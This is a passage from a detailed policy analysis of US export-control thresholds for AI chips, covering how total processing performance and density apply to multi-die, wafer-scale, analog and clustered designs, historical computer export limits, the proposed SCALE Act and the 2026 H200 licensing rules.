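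It is also somewhat unclear what counts as four bits. In Nvidia's own 4-bit format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so a number takes up 4.5 bits on average. The technical notes in 3A090 don't mention shared scale factors. A chip that performs 1,100 trillion of these operations per second scores 4400 at 4 bits, which is below the limit, and 4950 at 4.5 bits, which is above it. The natural reading is 4 bits, since the shared factor is not part of either number being multiplied.

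### Packages of several dies

If the whole package counts as one chip, as BIS's guidance suggests, putting two identical dies in one package doubles TPP and leaves performance density unchanged. Two H20 dies in separate packages each have a TPP of 2,368 and fall outside 3A090. In one package, they would have a TPP of 4,736 on 1,628 mm², for a performance density of 2.9, and would fall under 3A090.b.

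This treatment makes sense if the link between the dies is fast enough for them to work as one processor, but 3A090 has no measure of the link's speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that some Nvidia products of the 2010s, such as the K80, also had several dies, connected by a relatively slow switch on the circuit board. Blackwell's two dies exchange data at about 10,000 gigabytes per second, by Nvidia's commonly quoted figure, so a program can treat them as a single chip.

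Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two of the company's older 910B processors. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* places it slightly below an H100 on paper, and its TPP of 12,032 is 76 percent of the H100's. The Institute for Progress estimated its performance when running models at about 60 percent of the H100's, so TPP may overstate its relative performance by roughly a quarter. Possible reasons include the speed of the link between its dies (commonly quoted at 540 gigabytes per second), Huawei's less mature software, and the chip's slightly slower memory.

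Counting TPP by package may become harder to justify as links between packages improve. Two dies joined by a fast connection across a circuit board can do nearly the same work as two dies in one package, but BIS would count their TPPs separately.

### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Some designers avoid HBM and store the model's weights in fast memory on the processor die. The best known is the American company Groq. According to *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey of hardware for running language models, Groq's first chip measured 25 by 29 millimeters and performed more than one trillion operations per second per mm². At 8 bits, that gives a TPP of at least 5800 and a density above 8, so the chip falls under 3A090.a.

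The Groq chip's TPP is a little over a third of the H100's, but this is a very poor guide to how the two compare. By commonly quoted specifications, the Groq chip reads its on-chip memory at 80,000 gigabytes per second, 24 times the H100's rate. But that memory holds only 230 megabytes, so a 40-gigabyte model that fits on one H100 needs 174 Groq chips. If the chips read their shares of the weights one after another, they take about 0.5 milliseconds per token in total. Before counting delays between chips, that allows up to 2,000 tokens per second for one user, compared with 84 on the H100.

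A company could keep most of this advantage in a chip that needs no license under 3A090. A die of 725 mm² stays outside both tiers if its TPP is below 2320, or 290 trillion 8-bit operations per second. With the same on-chip memory, 174 such chips would take about 0.28 milliseconds for the arithmetic on each token, less than the 0.5 milliseconds for reading the weights. The slower multipliers would therefore cause almost no delay for a single user. They would matter when the chips served many users at once, and buying 174 large chips to run one model is expensive in any case. Neither TPP nor performance density measures the speed of the on-chip memory, which makes the design fast, and the area that memory occupies would help keep the density low.

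Another approach places the arithmetic circuits beside or inside the main memory. *Sangam* (2025) proposes such an accelerator and puts its decode throughput at 10.3 times an H100's for Llama 2 7B and 6.4 times for Llama 3 70B. Single-user decode with 8-bit weights takes two operations per byte read, so a chip that reads 100,000 gigabytes per second can use only 200 trillion operations per second. A chip built with just that much compute would have a TPP of 1600, the lowest the entry covers, and 30 times the H100's memory bandwidth. No one sells such a chip, but TPP could understate computing in memory more than any other design in this section.

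Density also works badly for this approach. Memory dies don't count toward the applicable area, even if they do some of the arithmetic. Suppose a product has a TPP of 1700 and its only FinFET logic is a 100 mm² controller. Its density would be 17, almost as high as an H100's, because BIS doesn't count the silicon that contains most of its multipliers.

### Wafer-scale chips

The American company Cerebras builds processors that take up most of a silicon wafer, so data moving between parts never leaves the silicon. According to the survey, its third version, the WSE-3, is 57 times the size of the largest graphics processor. The second version, the WSE-2, consists of 84 connected dies and holds 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The WSE-2's commonly quoted speed is 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 120,000, or 25 times the limit.

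The wafer's performance density is only about 2.6, less than half the A100's, because so much of its area is memory. This doesn't affect its classification, because its TPP alone is high enough to bring it under 3A090. If the same wafer were cut into 84 separate chips, each would be about 550 mm² with a TPP of 1429, and none would fall under 3A090. Treating the wafer differently from the separate chips is reasonable because the wafer has dense wiring between its dies, although BIS's thresholds don't measure that wiring.

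TPP also gives a fair idea of the wafer's speed. The survey reports that the WSE-2 runs Llama 3 8B at 2,700 tokens per second. An H100 reading 16-bit weights can reach at most about 209 tokens per second for one user. If the WSE-2 figure is also for one user, the WSE-2 is about 13 times as fast as the H100, with 7.6 times the TPP.

The 2022 test worked much less well for the WSE-2. The chip has 12 Ethernet ports for external communication, with a total bandwidth of about 300 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. That was half the old interconnect threshold, so the most powerful single processor on the market apparently fell outside the entry. Gupta and colleagues note that the revised thresholds included it.

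### Analog and optical processors

In 2022 BIS explicitly covered analog circuits and counted each of their operations as 8 bits. The current text applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" and no longer includes a separate calculation for analog circuits.

A chip that multiplies with voltages or light almost always has some digital circuits to prepare the inputs and process the results. It is unclear whether the analog units of such a chip count toward its TPP. On one reading, a single digital unit brings the chip under the entry, and the exporter then adds up the TPP of all its processing units, including the analog ones. On the other, only the digital units count. Suppose a chip performs 1,000 trillion analog operations and 100 trillion 8-bit digital operations per second. If the analog operations are also counted as 8-bit, the first reading gives a TPP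 of 8800 and the second gives 800.

The first reading still doesn't settle which bit length to use. An exporter could use the resolution of the circuits that convert digital inputs to analog signals. At 4 bits, the example chip would score exactly 4800. But electrical noise may make the real accuracy lower than the converter's resolution. *Back to Bits* (2025) proposes extending Claude Shannon's framework for measuring communication to cover computing as well. For an analog chip, such an approach might count the signal levels that a circuit can reliably distinguish, so 64 levels would count as 6 bits regardless of the resolution listed on the datasheet.

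Existing products are not yet fast enough for this to matter much. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a photonic processor that, by its commonly quoted specifications, performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is about 1050 even if every optical operation counts. A faster successor would raise a second problem, because optical and analog dies are often made with older planar processes. Planar dies add nothing to the applicable area, so using them would raise the performance density or leave it undefined.

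### General-purpose processors

CPUs with built-in matrix circuits can also reach the thresholds, but makers rarely publish the number needed to check. CSET recommended that BIS explain how to calculate operations per second for a commercial CPU. Clock speed is one source of confusion, because the formula uses a single figure while a CPU's clock speed varies considerably with heat and workload. A CPU with 128 cores, each performing 1,024 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle, has a TPP of about 4190 at 2 billion cycles per second and about 6710 at 3.2 billion. BIS asks for the theoretical peak, which suggests using the higher figure, although the chip may never sustain that speed on matrix arithmetic.

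### Systems that join many weaker chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system. The comparison below multiplies single-chip specifications by the number of chips in each system, using the B200's figures for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. The power figures are commonly quoted estimates.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia 72-chip system |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 12,032 | 36,000 |
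| Total TPP | 4.62 million | 2.59 million |
| Total memory bandwidth, GB/s | 1.23 million | 0.58 million |
| Power, kilowatts | about 560 | about 145 |

Each Huawei chip has a third of the B200's TPP, but Huawei's complete system has 1.8 times the TPP of Nvidia's because it uses more chips. It also uses more than twice as much electricity per unit of TPP. Huawei's system can reach its peak total only if the work divides evenly among all 384 chips.

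Export thresholds don't stop Huawei from selling its own chips in China, but Huawei's system shows that a per-chip limit is a poor guide to how powerful a machine a buyer can build. Under 4A090, a computer's classification follows the chip inside it. A cabinet with 384 chips of TPP 1590 would have a total TPP of about 610,000, equal to about 39 H100s, yet no part of it would reach the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the general point that export controls rely on someone being able to prevent restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do so.

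Of the limits in 3A090, the density limits come closest to restricting the combining of chips. Two Nvidia products give an idea of how much these limits add to the cost of doing so. The B30A, a chip proposed for China, has half the B300's processing power and about the same density. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with equal peak performance and memory bandwidth. The H20 has a much lower density. At the rental prices Yan and colleagues used, enough H20s to match the TPP of one H800 would cost 2.3 times as much per hour.

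Halving a chip without lowering its performance density barely raises the cost of a large cluster, but low density raises it noticeably. This supports BIS's decision to use density, at least for training. The extra cost of low density disappears for decode, where the H20 is cheaper per token than the H800.

### The argument against hardware thresholds

Gupta and colleagues reject the whole threshold approach. They examined Hunyuan-Large's published code and found the techniques Tencent used to train the model on H20s. They argue that such methods will keep making weaker chips more useful. They also expect that if BIS lowers the TPP limits, chipmakers will produce new chips just below them, because the Chinese market is too valuable to give up.

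The techniques they list weaken TPP as a measure to different degrees. Training mostly with 16-bit numbers can be up to 2.5 times as fast as 32-bit training on an A100, but BIS already counted this performance because the A100's TPP reflects its 16-bit speed. Dividing a model's data among many chips helps with limited memory but does not change the amount of arithmetic. Using a mixture-of-experts model is the technique that reduces the arithmetic. Hunyuan-Large, for example, uses 52 billion weights per token, a fraction of its total.

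Even so, training on slower chips takes many more chip-hours. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. For Hunyuan-Large, a trillion tokens would need about 1.5 million chip-hours on H20s and 220,000 on H100s, if both reach 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. A company with 10,000 H20s could finish that in six days. Because of the thresholds, training in the same time takes nearly seven times as many chips, which a buyer as large as Tencent could manage.

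Defenders of the thresholds can reply that the best-known Chinese successes exposed gaps that BIS later closed. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the 2023 limits covered it.

Other evidence points to problems with enforcement rather than with the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues show that Tencent researchers used A100s for one model and eight H100s for another. Both chips have been over the limits since 2022, so the company must have bought them earlier, rented them or obtained them in some other way that a different threshold would not have prevented. In the TSMC case, Huawei acquired more than two million advanced dies through shell companies, according to the Institute for Progress. A 910B die has a TPP of about 6000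 and a density of about 9, so 3A090.a clearly covers it and the thresholds were strict enough.

This reply is less convincing for the H20. BIS wrote the 2023 limits after studying the A800 and H800, and Nvidia still designed a chip within them that Chinese companies wanted by the hundreds of thousands. Gupta and colleagues are right that a compute threshold encourages such designs, although their example depends on memory as well as software. They emphasize the H20's large memory, and a limit on memory is also a hardware threshold.

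As an alternative, they suggest that the government identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see how far a foreign developer could get. BIS could then see what its current limits allow in practice, including the effect of better software. It would still have to turn the results into limits that a company can check on a datasheet, because exporters need to know whether a particular shipment requires a license.

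## What happens to fixed thresholds as chips improve

BIS has kept the TPP limit at 4800 since October 2022. When Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, a chip at that level was among the fastest in the world. Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, has a TPP nearly 12 times the limit.

### How fast Nvidia's chips improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. They used peak speeds without sparsity. The last column below compounds their yearly growth rates over five years, the time between the A100 and the B300.

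| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3 percent | 1.43 | 11.3 times |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4 percent | 1.67 | 8.0 times |
| Memory size | 23.4 percent | 3.29 | 2.9 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6 percent | 3.41 | 2.8 times |
| Launch price | 14.8 percent | 5.03 | 2.0 times |
| Power consumption | 4.6 percent | about 15 | 1.3 times |

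At the 16-bit rate, the A100's TPP of 4992 would grow to about 56,200 in five years. The B300's TPP is 56,000, based on the 4-bit speed of 14,000 trillion operations per second that Del Sozzo and colleagues give. The close match is partly luck, because the B300's 16-bit speed is only seven or eight times the A100's, and the rest of the increase comes from its unusually fast 4-bit format.

The long-run rate also includes a jump that Nvidia cannot easily repeat. The company added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trend will continue at the same pace, because recent gains came partly from shorter number formats and from joining several dies, and both may soon yield less.

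Because arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory bandwidth, a limit on TPP goes out of date faster. If BIS set each limit at the level of the best current chip, and these rates held, the best chips would reach ten times the TPP limit in less than five years, but would take more than eleven years to reach ten times the memory bandwidth limit.

### The gap between the best chip and the best exportable chip

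Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the B300 with the best Nvidia chip that could go to restricted countries. Under the tightened rules that was the H20, and they put the gap at 23.6 times. After President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, it fell to 3.54 times. The TPP formula reproduces both ratios:

- B300: 14,000 × 4 = 56,000
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2368, and 56,000 ÷ 2368 = 23.6
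- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 56,000 ÷ 15,832 = 3.54

The gap would also have been 3.54 under the October 2022 rules, because they allowed the H800, which has the same TPP as the H200. On this measure, approving the H200 fully reversed the 2023 tightening. However, the H200 is exportable only with a license, whereas the H20 was below the published thresholds.

Both ratios depend heavily on the choice of measure.

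| | B300 compared with H20 | B300 compared with H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, counting the B300's 4-bit speed | 23.6 times | 3.54 times |
| TPP, counting the B300's 8-bit speed | 15.2 times | 2.27 times |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 2.57 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 times | 1.67 times |

The per-dollar figures are also from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who warn that launch prices for these chips are hard to establish. The gap is much smaller per dollar than per chip because the H20 costs less than a quarter as much as a B300. For a buyer who can install as many chips as it wants, the cost per unit of TPP probably matters more than the speed of each chip. Memory bandwidth matters most for decode with few users, and the H20 has half the B300's bandwidth.

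With a fixed limit, the TPP gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best uncontrolled chip grows whenever Nvidia releases a faster one. If the trend in 16-bit performance continued and the best uncontrolled chip stayed at the H20's level, Nvidia's best chip would have about 100 times the H20's TPP by 2028.

### The case for letting the gap widen

Supporters of strict controls intend the gap to grow. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech given three weeks before BIS announced 3A090, Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for export controls and tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said this was no longer enough for technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the United States needed the largest lead possible.

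A sliding scale that allowed exports of chips two generations behind the newest would have cleared Nvidia's A100 for China in 2024, when the B200 appeared. The B200 has about 7 times the A100's TPP, and the gap would have stayed near that level if each new generation had brought a similar improvement and made another old chip exportable. Under a fixed limit, the gap can grow without any new decision by BIS.

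In his speech, Sullivan supported a large lead, but he did not mention a number or say that limits should never change. A fixed limit is one way to get that lead. BIS could also have raised the limit at half the rate at which chips improved, and the lead would still have grown.

A newer argument is about using AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a camp, including the AI company Anthropic, that thinks the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power before AI models can build their own successors. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive advantage, even a temporary lead matters a lot. The opposing camp sees AI that builds its successors as another step in the normal development of AI, and expects tighter controls to speed up China's efforts to supply itself.

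A country's total computing power, however, depends on how many chips it can use as well as how powerful each one is. Rhodium Group estimates that robust enforcement and an end to H200 licenses would double the US lead in total computing power in 2027, from 6 times what Chinese firms can use to 12 times. In that scenario, the lead in 2030 ranges from 5 to 17 times, depending on how many chips China can make. The lead therefore depends heavily on Chinese production, which performance limits on American chips do not directly control.

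### The case against a fixed line

Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that a fixed limit ends up restricting products nobody considers advanced. The "small yard" is the narrow set of technologies that Sullivan said the government would protect, and the "high fence" is the strict control around it. Triolo, a partner at a consultancy that advises companies on China, thinks the set has grown because officials never defined "advanced" or updated the definition as the industry progressed. For example, when BIS adopted the 16/14-nanometer threshold for advanced logic factories in 2022, leading companies were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometers. BIS still used that threshold for the foundry presumption in 2025.

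Nvidia's top gaming cards show the same effect in 3A090. In 2023, Nvidia gave the RTX 4090D 11 percent less performance than the RTX 4090 to keep its TPP below 4800. By commonly quoted specifications, the 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 6700, and its version for China, the RTX 5090D, has about 4750, which is 29 percent less. BIS had not changed the limit, but Nvidia had to remove almost three times as large a share of the card's performance to meet it.

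Cheaper gaming cards have improved much more slowly. The RTX 4070 has a TPP of about 1870, and its successor, the RTX 5070, has about 1980. At that pace, mid-range cards will not reach the limit for a long time. The objection is correct about the most expensive gaming cards, which few people would call ordinary, but so far premature about the rest.

Chinese chips above the limit are a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,032, which is 2.5 times the limit and about 5 times the H20's TPP. If a Chinese company can buy a 910C at home, it loses little by being refused an American chip with a TPP of 5000. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe even the H200 as only marginally more powerful than the 910C, though the H200's TPP is about a third higher and its memory bandwidth is 50 percent higher.

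Supporters of the limit can argue that Huawei cannot make enough of these chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. A Chinese company that cannot get a 910C would still gain from a slower American chip. Both sides can therefore agree on the chips' specifications but disagree about whether limits on American sales should depend on how well Chinese chips perform or on how many are available.

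How the H20 and 910C compare also depends on the measure. The H20 has only a fifth of the 910C's TPP but 25 percent more memory bandwidth. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*, the committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, writes that the H20 "far surpasses China's indigenous capability" for running models. That can be true for decode despite the H20's lower TPP.

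Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls in general work over the long run. They point to Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the first industrial revolution, which did not stop the machines from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is of little help in judging a delay of a few years, and they accept that the chip controls make computing power more expensive and harder to obtain in the short term.

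### How the United States moved its earlier limits on computers

The United States had moved a performance limit before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of fast computers based on their composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. The table lists the civilian limit through 1999 and the general limit after that.

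| Date | Limit for China and similar countries, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has grown slightly more slowly. Officials raised the limit when companies outside the United States could supply similar machines or when ordinary business computers approached it.

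Congress slowed the process by requiring the president to report to it and then wait before relaxing the limits. Under *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy*, the Commerce Department's 1999 rule, a related threshold could rise only about 180 days after the report. According to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the department's report on its export controls, changes announced in August 2000 also had to wait. The waiting period had fallen to 60 days by 2006. These delays matter because, at Nvidia's growth rate for 16-bit performance, chips improve about 27 percent in 180 days and 8 percent in 60.

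The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS and found that the president's report did not fully address what a 1998 law required. The report focused on how widely available such computers were. According to an earlier GAO report, the law also required an assessment of how the computers could be used and what those uses would mean for national security. A limit raised to follow the market can pass a militarily important level without anyone checking.

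Buyers could also connect many permitted computers. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary machines were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and BIS considered their performance when it set a new limit (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006). BIS later tried to address the same problem with performance density.

### Why BIS replaced the measure in 2006

By then the metric behind the limit, CTP, was also out of date. Makers of cheap processors had added circuits for operations on short numbers to speed up video and sound, and BIS found that counting these operations could overstate a machine's value for scientific computing by up to a factor of two. By comparison, the B300's 4-bit speed raises its TPP by 56 percent. The other complaint was that CTP rated cheap systems as highly as specialized ones. It mainly concerned vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction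 to a whole row of numbers.

Exporters calculate the new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), by multiplying the peak 64-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. BIS chose the weights from benchmark results to roughly approximate how much of the peak each type of machine reaches in practice. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and BIS required a license above 0.75 WT.

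A machine with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second therefore scored 1.8 WT if it was a vector system and 0.6 WT if it was not, so only the vector system needed a license. TPP has no such correction for how much of a chip's peak is usable.

BIS considered other measures before choosing APP, including a simple count of processors and formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. It rejected them because they were difficult to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Chip datasheets now usually list memory bandwidth, so confidentiality would be a weaker reason not to add it to 3A090.

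The 2006 rule also explains the source of its numbers more fully than the later chip rules do. For some of the lower limits, BIS found a chip that matched the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. One of these chips was Intel's 386, a processor from the 1980s. For a limit on software and technology, BIS used manufacturers' projections of the chips they would have in production by the end of 2007. BIS had therefore derived limits from individual chips before, which makes it more plausible that it did so with the A100. Its use of projections also shows that it can set a limit for products that do not exist yet.

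The new limit also became outdated quickly. A single H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Even with the lower weight, it scores about 20 WT, or 27 times the 2006 limit for an entire computer.

This history supports reviewing a performance limit regularly more than it supports raising it at any particular rate. Much of the pressure to raise the computer limits came from processors that many companies sold in large numbers worldwide. Far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips, so the United States can probably keep a fixed limit on them for longer than it could on computers.

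### Tying the limit to Chinese chips

Triolo would tie the thresholds to the American frontier, defining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, or the later Feynman generation. He would also have an industry advisory panel help BIS review the thresholds regularly. The proposal would keep American companies in the Chinese market, but the limit would rise with every new Nvidia generation even if Chinese chips did not improve.

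House Select Committee on China (2025), an August letter from Moolenaar to the Commerce Secretary, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" instead. American companies could sell chips no more than slightly better than the best one China makes in commercial quantities. BIS would set the limit from an annual intelligence assessment, using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. China's total computing power would have to stay below 10 percent of the US total.

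Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill in April 2026, the House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It sets the limit at no more than 110 percent of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip must be in steady production at a volume that could meet at least 25 percent of yearly AI hardware demand from China and the other covered countries. If no chip qualifies, BIS must review all applications under a policy of denial. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes the resulting limits as predictable for companies.

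The table shows what would happen if the Ascend 910C qualified and BIS applied the 110 percent separately to each measure. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second.

| Measure | Ascend 910C | Limit at 110 percent | A100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,032 | 13,235 | 4992 | 2368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,200 | 3,520 | 2,039 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 784 | 862 | 600 | 900 | 900 |

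The A100 would be within all three limits. The H20 is below the current thresholds but would exceed two of the three limits. The bill does not specify whether a chip must stay below every limit or whether BIS could combine the measures into one score. The bill's third measure is "memory capacity bandwidth", which could mean capacity, bandwidth or both.

It is also unclear whether the 910C would qualify. The 2025 letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in China that year. Three Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s. If demand consisted only of these 1.5 million chips, Huawei's share would be 13 percent by number of chips, short of the required 25 percent. Measured by TPP, its share would be 44 percent if all the Ascends were 910Cs. The bill does not specify which measure to use. It excludes chips made outside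 China, so the 910Cs that Huawei built from TSMC's dies would not count toward the 25 percent.

The production test could also work against one of the bill's stated aims, crowding out Chinese chips with American ones. If American sales reduced Huawei's output, production of its best chip might fall below 25 percent of demand, and BIS would have to start denying applications. Huawei would then have the market to itself and could increase production until its chip qualified again. Another clause normally bars the limit from falling from one year to the next, and the bill does not explain how that fits with a policy of denial when no chip qualifies.

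The cap on total computing power might make the rolling limit irrelevant. The bill lowers the cap from the letter's 10 percent to 5 percent of the hardware in the United States, with a presumption of denial for exports that would take China and the other covered countries over it. Even in Rhodium Group's most favorable scenario for the United States, a 17-fold lead in 2030, Chinese firms would have access to about 6 percent of the US total, so BIS would presume denial even for a chip well below the rolling limit.

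Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (2025) reports early praise for the 2025 letter from a technology group, while security advocates wanted a strict ban. One critic doubted that the United States could create a dependency that China "desperately wants to avoid". Because a chip takes years to design, an exporter would also have to guess how good Huawei's product would be by the time its own was ready.

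### Writing the fixed limits into law

Other proposals in Congress would make the existing limits harder to change. A draft amendment from September 2025 (House of Representatives, 2025) still counted chips with a TPP of 4800 among the "most powerful" AI chips. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered in June 2026, would put the TPP limits of 4800, 2400 and 1600 into statute, along with their density conditions.

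Mast's text also includes the three memory and interconnect limits that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese customers in April 2025, which makes that report more credible. The text would bar BIS from changing the parameters until 24 months after it sends Congress a national AI strategy. At the 16-bit growth rate, the best chips would become about 2.6 times as fast in those 24 months.

To avoid restricting ordinary products, the amendment excludes CPUs and any chip, whatever its TPP, that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers. It adds a second test for data center chips, under which BIS would have to deny every license for China if the chip first went on sale after January 1, 2026, and reached the 2023 limits. This test would still allow a license for an H200 but not for a new chip with a third of its TPP.

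## The 2026 limits for sales to China and for overseas data centers

BIS added two numerical tests in 2026 without changing the thresholds in 3A090. In January it made license applications for China eligible for case-by-case review if the chips fall below set limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. In November it limited the total TPP that a data center can provide without a license to companies from China and certain other countries.

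### The January limits and the chips on sale

Until January 15, 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the usual type of main memory and includes HBM.

BIS wrote that the 2026 policy covers "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", along with less advanced chips, and named AMD's MI325X as a second example. In 2022 and 2023, it did not say which chips its numbers came from. The table applies the two limits to six chips, using commonly quoted specifications.

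| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,920 | 5,300 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 29,360 | 3,700 | No, TPP too high |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | about 4,000 | No, TPP too high |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both too high |

The MI325X's TPP is 0.4 percent below the limit of 21,000, which is the first whole thousand above the chip's score. BIS did not explain why it chose this limit, but it very likely did so that the MI325X would fall below it. A limit of 16,000 would have been enough for the H200 alone. The memory bandwidth limit is looser, at 8 percent above the MI325X's bandwidth, and no chip in the table exceeds only that limit.

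The treatment of Intel's Gaudi 3 suggests that BIS had particular products in mind more than a level of performance. The chip has less memory bandwidth than the H200 and is 7 percent slower at 8 bits. But it is just as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so its TPP is nearly twice the H200's and it remains subject to the presumption of denial. The extra 16-bit speed would help a buyer who trains in 16 bits but not one who works in 8.

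The B30A would pass with a score of about 20,000 at 8 bits, but its 4-bit speed raises the score to about 30,000, which is too high to pass. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says the Trump administration had already decided in November 2025 not to allow the chip's export.

BIS also defined memory bandwidth more carefully than in its earlier rules. An exporter must count every connection to DRAM, wherever the memory is, except those already counted in the declared interconnect bandwidth. Memory on the processor die is not DRAM, so it doesn't count. Groq's first chip relies on such memory, so it would fall below both limits.

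Nvidia could hardly design a new chip for China to fit these limits, as it did with the H20 under earlier ones. BIS's summary of the rule limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States. The amended regulation does not repeat that condition, but its cap on volume has much the same effect on a chip made only for China.

### What an exporter has to certify

That cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped for use in the United States, so a chip with no American sales has no allowance. The regulation states the cap in TPP, while the rule's introduction and a summary by the law firm Pillsbury state it in units. The two measures give the same result for a single model. The exporter counts American shipments from the chip's launch up to the application, so the allowance doesn't shrink when American data centers retire their H200s.

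An applicant must also meet several other conditions:

- **Supply.** Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers for any of the company's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **Testing.** The American laboratory that confirms a chip's TPP before shipment must also check its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.
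- **Users.** The buyer must screen its customers and secure the site. The applicant must list intended cloud customers from China, Russia and six other places, and military users must have no access, even remotely.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

Read literally, the last condition could stop a cloud customer from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does with its models.

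The supply condition is difficult to meet with newly made chips. IFP points out that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use much of the same memory, factory capacity and packaging. When those are scarce, making an H200 for China means making fewer Blackwells. An exporter could meet the condition more easily with H200s it already has in stock.

In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that BIS can check whether buyers follow the conditions on use once the chips are in China. Buyers can move the chips or hide behind shell companies. The laboratory test avoids this problem because it happens before export, but it confirms only what the chip can do.

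### The 25 percent payment

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped an H200 directly from Taiwan to China, BIS would still presume that the license should be denied. The chips must therefore enter the United States first, and Tang and Tran explain that the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they do. The January rule does not mention this payment. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money on import.

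### What Nvidia sold under the policy

A sale needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments. Tang and Tran cite reports from early 2026 that Beijing was approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the group of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries were negligible.

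China let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US license reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. This condition seems hard to reconcile with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad. The chips could go to Hong Kong, which counts as part of China for US export controls, or to Macau. Otherwise, BIS would have had to approve them despite the presumption.

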